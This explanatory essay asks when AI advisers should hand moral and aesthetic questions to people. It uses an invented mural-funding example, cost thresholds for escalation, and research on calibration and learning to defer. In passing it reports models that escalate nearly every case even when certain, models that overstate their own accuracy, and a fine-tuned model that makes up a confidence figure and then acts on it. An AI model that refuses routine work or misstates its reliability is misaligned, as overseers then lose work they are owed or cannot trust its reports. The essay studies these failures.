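# When AI Advisers Should Ask People for Creative and Moral Judgement

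## What it means for an AI adviser to consult people

An AI adviser is a computer system, today usually built on a large language model, that recommends decisions to a person or group, or makes decisions for them. Such systems flag suspect scans for radiologists, help agencies decide on visas and benefits, and organize people's calendars and files. Many of these tasks raise questions that the system could settle itself or put to people. *Consultation* means that the system asks one or more people a question before a decision is made. The people consulted on a case are the *panel*, whether they are artists, committee members or residents. *Escalation* is narrower and means that the system hands a particular case to a person instead of acting on its own answer.

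Consulting people takes up their time, and an AI adviser that asks about everything saves them no work. But if it never asks, it will eventually delete the wrong file or approve a mural that everyone on the street hates. So it matters what counts as a good reason to ask.

### Three reasons to ask

An AI system reviewing a proposal to paint a mural on the side wall of a library may need to consult people for different reasons. The application may leave out the size of the wall, so the system lacks a fact. The application may be complete, but nobody has authorised the system to commit the money, so it lacks permission. Or the system may have both the facts and the authorisation, but the mural shows a former mayor whom half the neighbourhood honours and the other half blames for the demolition of their homes. Whether the picture belongs on the wall is then a question of values and taste, which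 the system has no standing to settle.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, separates missing facts from missing permission for AI agents, which carry out errands such as sending email, moving files or making purchases. An agent that asks which of two files named "final_report.pdf" the user means needs a fact. An agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file can have every fact and still need permission. The difference affects what an agent does after it gets an answer. Pochampally gave language models simulated errands and sent the same go-ahead whenever one stopped to ask something. Models that had asked only for permission then acted in 117 of 120 cases. When they had asked about timing, they acted only a third of the time, as one would expect, since the go-ahead did not answer their question.

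The errands in DelegationBench have an owner who can say yes or no. Questions of value often have no such owner, though private ones come close. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies assistants' replies to users, distinguishes "I'd recommend checking with a doctor", which refers the user to someone who knows more, from "What matters most to you here?", which asks the user to consult his or her own values. The second reply works in private matters because the person who answers also lives with the result. When the question is about a mural, several thousand people live with the result, and they do not agree.

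### Why questions of value and taste are different

More data can supply a missing fact, but a disagreement over values may persist however much data people have, because, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues, the parties disagree in part about which facts matter and how. Both halves of the neighbourhood may accept the same history of the mayor's term in office and still disagree. Courts that use software to predict reoffending face a sharper version of this problem. Data can show how often the software flags people who would not have reoffended, and how often it clears people who then do. But Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, expect reasonable people to disagree about how many mistakes of one kind a community should accept to avoid one of the other. Some of that disagreement is factual, such as how prison affects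 a person's chances of work, so research can narrow it, though it is hard to see how research could end it.

Some philosophers doubt that options always have a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls values incommensurable when no common measure covers them, with liberty and equality as its example, and calls two options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. Careers in law and philosophy might be incomparable, and if they are, finer measurement will not show which is better. This also limits how far developers can solve the problem through training. One successful training method rewards a model when a program verifies that its answer is correct, but *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) quotes researchers in that field who concede that moral problems typically have several valid answers, unlike most problems in mathematics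 and coding.

Taste raises a separate problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces back to Kant. Pessimists about aesthetic testimony hold that if a friend tells you a painting is beautiful without giving reasons, you cannot legitimately judge it beautiful on their word. You have to see it, or at least a good reproduction. Optimists hold that you can rely on your friend's word under certain conditions. An AI adviser's bare "yes" to a mural is the same kind of testimony, so if the pessimists are right, a committee that passes it on has not made an aesthetic judgement. Even the optimists grant that testimony cannot supply appreciation of a work, so a city that wants somebody to have appreciated the mural before paying for it must still show it to somebody.

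None of this yet explains why the *system* should not pick one of the reasonable answers, perhaps more wisely than a committee would. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with an analogy. If you have a fine record as an investor, and your friend spends on impulse and loves risky bets, you would manage your friend's money better, but that gives you no right to manage it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks what any use of power is for, how people exercise it, and who they are. His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google built a decentralised phone protocol that could not augment manual tracing. He objects that how to weigh privacy against public health was a decision for the public health authorities of democratic states, whether or not the companies weighed them correctly.

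Some theorists deny that who decides is a separate question. They consider power legitimate if it reaches the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. On that view, a good enough adviser would not need a panel. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that a moral complaint remains even when the outcome is excellent. Lazar allows that the good done might override the complaint, which is plausible in an emergency but less so in a decision about a library wall.

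Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that proof that a rule was objectively correct would justify imposing it. Nobody can produce that proof, because people are unsure which moral view is right and whether there is a single right one. Democratic procedures are meant to provide a political justification instead, which is that the people affected by the rule had a say in it. Steingrüber and Baum are not sure that the procedures succeed, and they suspect that neither experts alone nor the public alone will be enough. They also show why it is risky to defend public votes on grounds of accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem states, roughly, that a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows. It assumes that voters judge independently and are right more often than wrong. It also assumes that a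 correct answer exists, which is in doubt for moral questions.

A public body also has a legal reason to care. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), administrative law ties the legitimacy of state decisions to reasons, transparency, participation and review, so an accurate system can still fall short. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that people who already hold legitimate power need no new mandate to use it, so the public need not vote on every mural. They worry about power shifting to someone else. If a city council has asked an arts committee to choose murals, the committee may do so. The firm that built the committee's software has no such mandate, and if the committee merely passes on the software's verdicts, the firm's choices start to determine which murals go up.

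### Four ways to divide the work

How much work an AI system does can vary independently of how much authority it holds. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that its participants judged how much an AI should carry out separately from where consequential decisions should stay. Four arrangements cover most of the practical possibilities.

| Arrangement | Plain example |
| --- | --- |
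| The system recommends and people decide | A program marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| The system decides and escalates exceptions | A shop's support program refunds small purchases and passes disputed claims to an employee |
| The system offers options and a group selects | A program draws four layouts for a playground, and the parents vote for one |
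| A group sets rules and the system applies them | A council bans advertising on murals, and a program rejects every design with a company logo |

Advice can convey values without stating them, even though recommendation looks like the safest of these for questions of value because people make the final decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who treat a model's output as neutral information may adopt its values without realising it, and cites studies that found systematic political and cultural leanings in widely used models.

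When the system decides and escalates exceptions, people save far more time, since most cases never reach them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "handover" for the moment when a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. For questions of fact, that limit is at least a familiar idea, but a question of values may not appear to reach it. The system can have a fluent and confident answer about the mayor's portrait, and then nothing triggers the handover.

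A group that is given a list of options has a real choice, but only among those options. Parents who vote on four playground layouts, for example, cannot vote for a garden. Lazar counts shaping other people's options as a way of exercising power over them. Whether the limit matters depends on who drew up the list and whether the group can reject it.

When people set rules for an AI, they make their judgements before the cases arise. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes this for self-driving cars, arguing that society, not programmers alone, should agree on how a car weighs its passengers against pedestrians in a crash. Current models seem able to follow such rules when they are clear. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined the correct decision, and they scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, averaging their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where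 they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. However, the cases were synthetic and the rules left little to interpret. A rule such as "No company logos" is similarly clear, but to apply "Nothing that demeans a neighbour", a system has to decide what counts as demeaning, which the council thought it had settled.

These arrangements can easily be combined. For example, a fund could let software enforce the ban on logos but send portraits of politicians to a panel. *Human-controllable AI* proposes dividing cases by risk: the AI has full autonomy for routine work, makes proposals under mandatory human supervision when the risk is moderate, and plays a purely supporting role when the risk is high. This scheme is sensible for surgical robots, but it would wrongly leave decisions about murals to the AI, because murals endanger nobody even though judging them requires taste.

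### What "human in the loop" covers

People often describe any of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that developers can use for further training. For consultation, it is more useful to limit the phrase to arrangements in which a person must approve, or can stop, each decision a system makes. The European Commission's ethics guidelines use a similar definition. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, quotes it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" and notes that this is often impossible and not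 always desirable. The guidelines therefore also recognise a human *on* the loop, who takes part in designing the system and monitors it at work.

Being in the loop, by the narrow definition, is a poor measure of how much people decide. The radiologist and the parents who vote are in the loop, and the shop employee is in it only for disputed claims. The councillors who banned logos are outside it unless they can also stop individual rejections, yet they may have had more influence on the city's walls than anyone who approves designs one at a time.

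The phrase also covers very different roles for the person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes set-ups ranging from trivial monitoring to a single action at the end to involved interaction. Gaube and colleagues warn of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) therefore urge lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine together as one system, instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine.

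Even a person with full authority may rely on the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to overlook something it failed to flag, when one's own judgement would have done better. In a consultation, it can lead panel members to repeat the system's answer instead of giving their own.

### An invented arts fund

In this invented example, a city arts fund receives 1,000 mural proposals a year. An AI adviser reads each proposal and recommends accepting or refusing it. The fund then either follows the recommendation or sends the proposal to a panel. Each panel review costs 60, mostly for the members' time. A wrong decision costs 240, whether the fund accepts a mural it should have refused and has to paint over it, or refuses one it should have accepted.

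Having the panel review every case would cost the fund 60,000 a year. Without any reviews, the fund would pay 240 for each mistake the adviser makes, which is as much as four reviews cost. The system sends a case to the panel when the adviser's estimated chance of being right falls below a *threshold*, which is determined by this four-to-one ratio.

For this arithmetic, a decision is wrong if a careful panel that had not seen the recommendation would have decided differently. This definition works well enough for a design that does not fit its wall. It is less reliable for the mayor's portrait, because two careful panels might disagree about it. The figure of 240 also leaves out the grievance of residents whom nobody asked. If the adviser could predict a panel's verdict on the portrait with 99 per cent confidence, the fund would skip the review on cost alone, but residents could still object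 that the decision was not the adviser's to make.

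## Setting the point at which the system stops and asks

The arts fund can find its threshold by comparing what it costs to act with what it costs to ask. Let p be the adviser's chance of being right about a proposal. If the fund follows the recommendation, it pays nothing when the adviser is right and 240 when the adviser is wrong, so on average it pays (1 − p) × 240. If it sends the proposal to the panel, it pays 60. Assume for now that the panel never makes a mistake. Asking is then cheaper when

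60 < (1 − p) × 240

Dividing both sides by 240 gives 0.25 < 1 − p, so the system should ask when p is below 0.75. The same steps work for any two costs:

threshold = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises expected cost if the system's estimate of p is accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If asking costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should never ask.

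Suppose the adviser has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 700 of the year's 1,000 proposals and a 60 per cent chance on the other 300. Acting on its recommendation then costs an average of 12 per proposal in the first group and 96 in the second.

| Policy | 700 proposals at 95% | 300 proposals at 60% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always act | 8,400 | 28,800 | 37,200 |
| Always ask | 42,000 | 18,000 | 60,000 |
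| Ask below 75% | 8,400 | 18,000 | 26,400 |

The fund needs only a rough estimate of the cost of an error, because with these two groups the third policy is the cheapest for any error cost between 150 and 1,200. The exact figure would matter more if many proposals lay close to the threshold, but a wrong choice there adds little cost. At p = 0.70, for example, acting costs 72 and asking costs 60.

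The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose instead that accepting a bad mural costs 400 and refusing a good one costs 80. The fund should then accept a mural that is more than 85 per cent likely to be good, refuse one that is less than 75 per cent likely to be good, and ask only in between. It would refuse many murals that are probably good without asking anybody, so it might reconsider whether a wrong refusal costs only 80.

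### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The system has only an estimate of p, and the rule works only if that estimate has good *calibration*, meaning that the system is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose the adviser is overconfident by 20 points. It then reports 80 per cent for the 300 difficult proposals, which is above the threshold, so none of them reaches the panel. The fund pays 37,200, the same as it would with no rule.

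If the adviser were overconfident by only 10 points, it would report 70 per cent and the fund would lose nothing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant bias costs more, but in this example the cost rises in a single jump because the proposals fall into two groups. Underconfidence can be worse. If the adviser reported 70 per cent for the 700 easy proposals, the panel would have to review everything, at a cost of 60,000.

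In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026), an independent researcher, studies a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its answer. He derives a bound on the extra cost of a poor estimate and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The arts fund illustrates this, because its rule is already the best possible and 20 points of overconfidence still wipe out the entire saving.

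### When the panel can be wrong

A tired panel at the end of a long meeting may not decide as a careful one would. Suppose that the panel is wrong on a share e of the cases it receives. Asking then costs 60 plus e × 240, and the system should ask when

60 + e × 240 < (1 − p) × 240

which means that p must be below 0.75 − e. The threshold falls by exactly the panel's error rate. Shaikh reaches the same result for his two models: the threshold is the larger model's chance of being right, minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error.

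With a panel that errs on 10 per cent of cases, the threshold is 65 per cent and each review costs 84 in all. The fund should still send the 300 difficult proposals to the panel, but its total cost rises to 33,600. At an error rate of 15 per cent, the saving disappears. A panel that is right 80 per cent of the time is not worth consulting at this price, even when the adviser is right only 60 per cent of the time, because asking costs 108 and acting costs 96. If panel members merely repeat the adviser's recommendation, the fund pays 60 for each review and still makes the same mistakes.

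### Whether an answer could change the decision

A panel's verdict settles a case, but an adviser may have many smaller questions, such as one for the artist about the paint or one for the owner about plans for the wall. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a test for such questions, called the *value of information*. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The system first works out the expected result of the best action available now. Then, for each possible answer, it works out the expected result of the best action after hearing that answer, and averages these results according to how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the expected result of acting now. The system should ask only if this value exceeds the burden of asking.

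Suppose a mural has a 60 per cent chance of deserving acceptance, so accepting it has an expected cost of 96. Asking about the paint will move the chance to 65 or 55 per cent, with equal probability. The fund would accept the mural either way, so the answer is worth nothing, although the adviser would learn something from it. Asking whether the owner plans to insulate the wall will move the chance to 90 or 30 per cent, again with equal probability. The fund would refuse the mural at 30 per cent, so the expected cost of a mistake falls from 96 to 48 and the question is worth up to 48.

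If a letter to the owner costs 10, the fund should write it before calling the panel. After a good answer, the fund can accept the mural, at an expected cost of 24. After a bad answer, refusing would be right only 70 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, so the panel should review the case at a cost of 60. Including the letter, the average cost is 52, compared with 60 for going straight to the panel.

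Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. In one test, the models had to guess animals and diagnose diseases, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. When the penalty for asking was low, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which required the same confidence for both tasks. A threshold calculated from the stakes would have been stricter about diseases, so this result counts against fixed thresholds more than against the fund's formula. The method also takes its probabilities from the model, so overconfidence remains a problem.

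According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has positive information value only if it changes the system's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its possible actions. An owner's "yes, go ahead" changes the authorisation, so it can be worth asking for even if the system learns nothing about the mural.

Models do not seem good at telling useful questions from useless ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The models could question a simulated operator, calibrated on sessions with 19 people, who knew facts missing from the records. A solver calculated whether each fact could change the best plan. In a task with two vehicles, learning that the first must be back by 10:00 changes the routes, but learning that the second must be back by 10:40 does not,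 though it sounds equally important. The models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that could change the plan and 32 to 41 per cent of the similar-sounding facts that could not.

The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. The operator would not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which many real people would answer, so the first range may overstate how often plans would fail in ordinary use. However, the operator treated both kinds of fact alike, so its strictness does not explain why the models found the useful ones only slightly more often.

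A fact can be very bad news and still not be worth asking about if it wouldn't change the decision. In another of these tasks, planning a blend of sweets, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same.

### The thresholds language models use

A developer can write the fund's rule into software around a model, but many systems let the model decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. They drew on records of four kinds of decision. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

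In the first of each test's two turns, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, the model received its own prediction and either acted on it or escalated to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with stronger and weaker hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. They treat this accuracy as the model's implicit threshold.

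The thresholds ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Under the formula, a threshold of 53 per cent makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as asking, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92 per cent makes sense if it costs about twelve times as much. No pair of costs justifies a threshold above 100 per cent. If the arts fund used these thresholds as strict cut-offs, it would send nothing to the panel under GPT-5-mini's and pay 37,200, while under Llama 3.3 70B's it would send everything and pay 60,000.

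Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91 per cent, 38 points above that of the larger model in its family, while in the Qwen3.5 family the larger model was more cautious. All eight models are smaller or older than the leading models of autumn 2026, so the numbers may not apply to those. The variation is still a good reason to measure a model's threshold before relying on it.

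To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and measured how often the model escalated without it. In 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition, the inferred estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. This evidence is indirect, since a model that escalated less for some other reason would also look overconfident. Averages can also hide the problem. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80 per cent overall, close to its actual 78 per cent, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

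They then tried to correct the behaviour of two models by telling them that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating (the arts fund's ratio), letting them reason for longer, or both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice between acting and asking, given that ratio.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
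| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither measure alone helped Qwen much. Extra reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. With both measures, it improved by almost 17 points, though it still chose wrongly about one time in five.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. After this training, it made the lower-cost choice in almost every test, including on film ratings, which were not in its training. When the researchers removed the hint, it made that choice in only about 84 per cent of tests across all cost ratios, and in between 48 and 68 per cent at four to one. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent,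 and then did the arithmetic correctly. At four to one, any accuracy above 75 per cent leads to acting without asking, so the model nearly always acted when it made up a figure in that range.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule without teaching it how often it was right. An organisation that wants to use the rule needs to get p from another source, most obviously the adviser's record on similar past cases.

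### Learning to defer

So far the panel has had the same error rate in every case. But a panel of painters may be excellent at judging composition and poor at judging whether a wall will hold its plaster. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, accounts for this by training a system to predict when a person would do better than the system.

Research on when a system should defer to a person grew out of work, beginning with C. K. Chow's, on programs that can decline to classify a case. That older approach gives every refusal the same penalty, as if whoever took over were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty with the loss that the person would actually cause on that case, and shows that the older approach is the special case in which this loss is always the same. Its example is a program that detects melanoma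 but is bad at recognising a form without pigment. Under the older approach, the program should pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should make the diagnosis itself, despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a decision-maker treats a group unfairly and the system treats that group better, the system should defer less often on the group's cases.

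Training such a system is difficult because its true objective, errors plus fees, changes abruptly whenever a decision changes, and standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also leads to the best deferral decisions. Their method needs only samples of the expert's past decisions, and it trains the system to predict and to defer at the same time. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish this from a two-stage approach, in which the predictor is already finished and only the deferral rule remains to be learned. A fund that buys its adviser from a software firm would be in the two-stage case.

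For several experts with different fees, the later paper *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests giving each expert a cost of α × error + β, where α is the price of a mistake and β is the fee. For the arts fund, α is 240 and the panel's β is 60. If the panel errs on 5 per cent of the difficult proposals, its expected cost is 72. A single muralist who charges 20 and errs on 20 per cent of them has an expected cost of 68. The fund should ask the muralist, because her lower fee outweighs the cost of her extra mistakes.

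The system can learn such error rates only from experience, which is expensive because standard training needs every expert's answer to every training case. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) consults at most one expert per training case and chooses the cases where the answer is likely to be informative. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40 per cent of the consultations. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) instead varies how many experts the system consults on each case once it is in use. On two sets of images, this was more accurate and cost less than always asking one expert or a fixed number of experts.

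What the expert knows also affects whether asking is worthwhile. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both an expert and what extra information to get for them. An expert who would be a poor choice without the information can be the best choice with it. For the fund, this might mean paying for a survey of the wall before the painters meet.

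Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, also let the system correct the expert's answer. If a forecaster always predicts temperatures that are too high, the system can learn to subtract the difference, so a forecast that seemed too inaccurate to buy becomes worth its fee. In a test on weather data, raising the fee fiftyfold cut the share of cases in which the system consulted an expert from 96 per cent to 0.1 per cent, as a cost rule would predict.

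In both 2026 papers' experiments, the experts were programs or simulated sensors, and Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers. The mathematics is the same for people, but people can get tired or resent having their answers corrected, so the size of the gains may differ.

### The need for a right answer

All of these methods need a reference answer to define p and e, just as a weather forecaster's error can be measured only once the actual temperature is known. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used recorded human choices, even for a set of moral dilemmas that they acknowledge have no objectively correct answer. The arts fund uses a careful panel's decision.

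This works when careful panels would agree. A p of 60 per cent then means that the adviser is missing something that a review will probably supply. But p can also be 60 per cent because careful panels would disagree, even if the adviser is missing nothing. Suppose the adviser correctly estimates that six in ten careful panels would accept the portrait of the former mayor and four in ten would refuse it. If the fund treats whichever panel it convenes as right by definition, e is zero, the threshold is 75 per cent, and the system should ask.

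Alternatively, the fund could count a panel as wrong whenever a second careful panel would have disagreed with it. Two such panels would disagree 48 per cent of the time, so the threshold drops to 27 per cent and the system should accept the portrait without asking anyone. The costs and the portrait are the same in both calculations, and the formula cannot determine which definition of "right" to use. Under the second definition, the fund should never pay for a review of a question on which careful panels are known to differ, because one panel's verdict cannot match other panels' verdicts more often than the majority view does.

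## Recognising moral questions the system should not settle alone

Suppose the adviser knows that 55 per cent of the city's residents would accept the portrait of the former mayor and 45 per cent would refuse it. If the fund draws five residents at random and lets the majority decide, they will accept the portrait about 59 per cent of the time. That is below the 75 per cent threshold, so the adviser asks. If the fund draws 1,000 residents, the majority will accept the portrait more than 99 per cent of the time, and the adviser has no reason to ask. The split among residents is the same in both cases. Confidence measures how predictable a verdict is, and a large panel's verdict can be predictable even when nearly half the city objects to it.

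In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) explains why a system needs to know what kind of disagreement it faces. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about a fact, and a system that already knows the cinema is closed can ignore Alice's. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, they need a fair compromise. If Emma thinks that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred disagrees, a system could treat their views as evidence, look for a compromise, or apply a moral theory and disregard both views. Each approach has defenders, and Robinson argues that the choice between them should depend on moral risk.

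An adviser can be as confident about Emma and Fred as about the cinema, so it needs signals other than its confidence to recognise a moral question. It can check whether people disagree or are undecided, whether its own answers change when the question is reworded, and whether there could be irreversible harm or effects on people who had no say.

### Predicting disagreement

The most direct signal is a forecast of how people would divide. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen residents would disagree. For the portrait, on which residents would split 55 to 45, this is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5 per cent. For a mural that 95 per cent would accept, it is 9.5 per cent. Unlike the adviser's confidence, this figure does not change with the size of the panel.

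The measure catches contested questions, but it also flags trivial ones, because residents may divide evenly over whether a border should be blue or green. It can also miss a small group with a serious grievance. The score is the same whether 5 per cent of residents object to a mural because it mocks their religion or because they dislike the colours.

The forecast also depends on whose judgements the system has learned from. Delphi, a language model first described in 2021, was an early attempt to predict moral judgements on a large scale. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On situations outside its training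 data, its answers matched the crowd-workers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

This is a good result for predicting the usual answer, but "it's wrong" doesn't show how many people would disagree. Delphi also did worse outside the population it had learned from. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether it would affirm the human rights of 213 groups. It failed in 1.3 per cent of cases overall and in about 6 per cent of those involving groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. Such forecasts can therefore miss both the objections of outsiders and any prejudice that the people in the data share. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi's answers as a model of what people judge, not as moral truth, and propose combining such models with explicit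 principles of justice.

### When people decline to choose

On some moral questions, people give similar answers even though each of them is torn. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, which reports a research team's experiments, describes an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness. Most participants rated the refusal close to neutral. On such a question, a firm verdict from an adviser would express more certainty than people have.

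The mayor's portrait is the opposite case, since few residents are undecided but the neighbourhood is split. A fund that looks only for indecision will miss this disagreement. Indecision can also be a false alarm, because people may decline to choose when the options are too similar, when they do not care, or when they do not want to be responsible for what happens to a stranger.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce people's disagreement and indecision. Each scenario described two patients who needed the same donated kidney, giving their ages, how many children depended on them and how much they drank before their diagnosis. The patients differed in only one of these respects in nine of the 14 scenarios, and in two or more in the other five. People had answered the same scenarios in an earlier study. Each model answered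 all 14 scenarios 60 times.

Across the scenarios, 17.31 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. For the eight models in this comparison, the share of answers that differed from the model's own usual choice ranged from 0.24 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This compares a crowd with a single model answering repeatedly, and one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that organisations would also use a single model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters in practice. The result at least shows that a fund cannot learn how divided people are by running its adviser many times and counting the answers.

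In further tests, when one patient had the advantage in every respect, the models agreed with people, and more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed with each other. When the advantages conflicted, most models often preferred the patient whom most people rejected. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of drinking and health. People also gave age a lot of weight, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness. The models' consistency therefore came partly from rigid priorities that people did not share.

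Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 scenarios with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it in every kind of scenario, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often among the models, though still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed how often some models chose the third option, but they still rarely chose it.

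Fine-tuning helped with part of this. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy when it had to pick a patient, and from 45 to 66 per cent when the coin was available. A simple decision tree did about as well with the same data. None of the four models had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

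These last two figures may make the models look worse than they are. Each person judged a different set of random pairs, so the models had to predict whether a particular person would hesitate, with no information about that person. The arts fund would only need to know how often people in general hesitate over a given case, which should be easier to predict.

### The Moral Machine test

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found what looks like the opposite behaviour. In their study, six models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the moral dilemmas, which came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should save when it cannot avoid a crash.

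Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It escalated 98 per cent of the crash dilemmas when given a hint about people's usual choice, and almost all of them without one. But when Dickerson and colleagues reran the kidney test at low and high randomness settings, it never flipped the coin. Several differences between the two tests could explain this.

| | Kidney test | Moral Machine test |
| --- | --- | --- |
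| Task | Choose a patient | Predict which group a person would save |
| Alternative to deciding | Flip a coin | Hand the decision to a person |
| When the model could take it | While choosing a patient | In a second turn, after its prediction |
| Use of the alternative | Rare | 68–100% of dilemmas |

The most important difference is probably that a coin flip leaves the choice of who gets the kidney to chance, whereas escalation leaves it to somebody else. A doctor might refuse to let chance decide but still want an ethics committee to decide. The fact that models rarely chose to flip a coin therefore does not show that they would fail to consult people if they could.

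The high escalation rates do not show that the models recognised a moral question either, although DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret them that way. With the hint, the models predicted people's choices with only 61 to 70 per cent accuracy. For five of the six models, this was below the threshold that the researchers had estimated from ordinary tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, so these models would be expected to escalate most cases this difficult, moral or not. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, had a threshold of 56 per cent and an accuracy of 61 per cent on the dilemmas. It would be expected to act on most of them, but it escalated 68 per cent. That is weak evidence, from a single model, that moral content made a difference. A better test would compare moral and ordinary cases that are equally hard to predict.

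### Answers that change with wording

If an adviser accepts a mural when the artist describes it but refuses it when a neighbour does, its verdict depends on something other than the mural. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for this kind of instability using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in several ways while keeping the conflict the same, and four other models judged all the versions.

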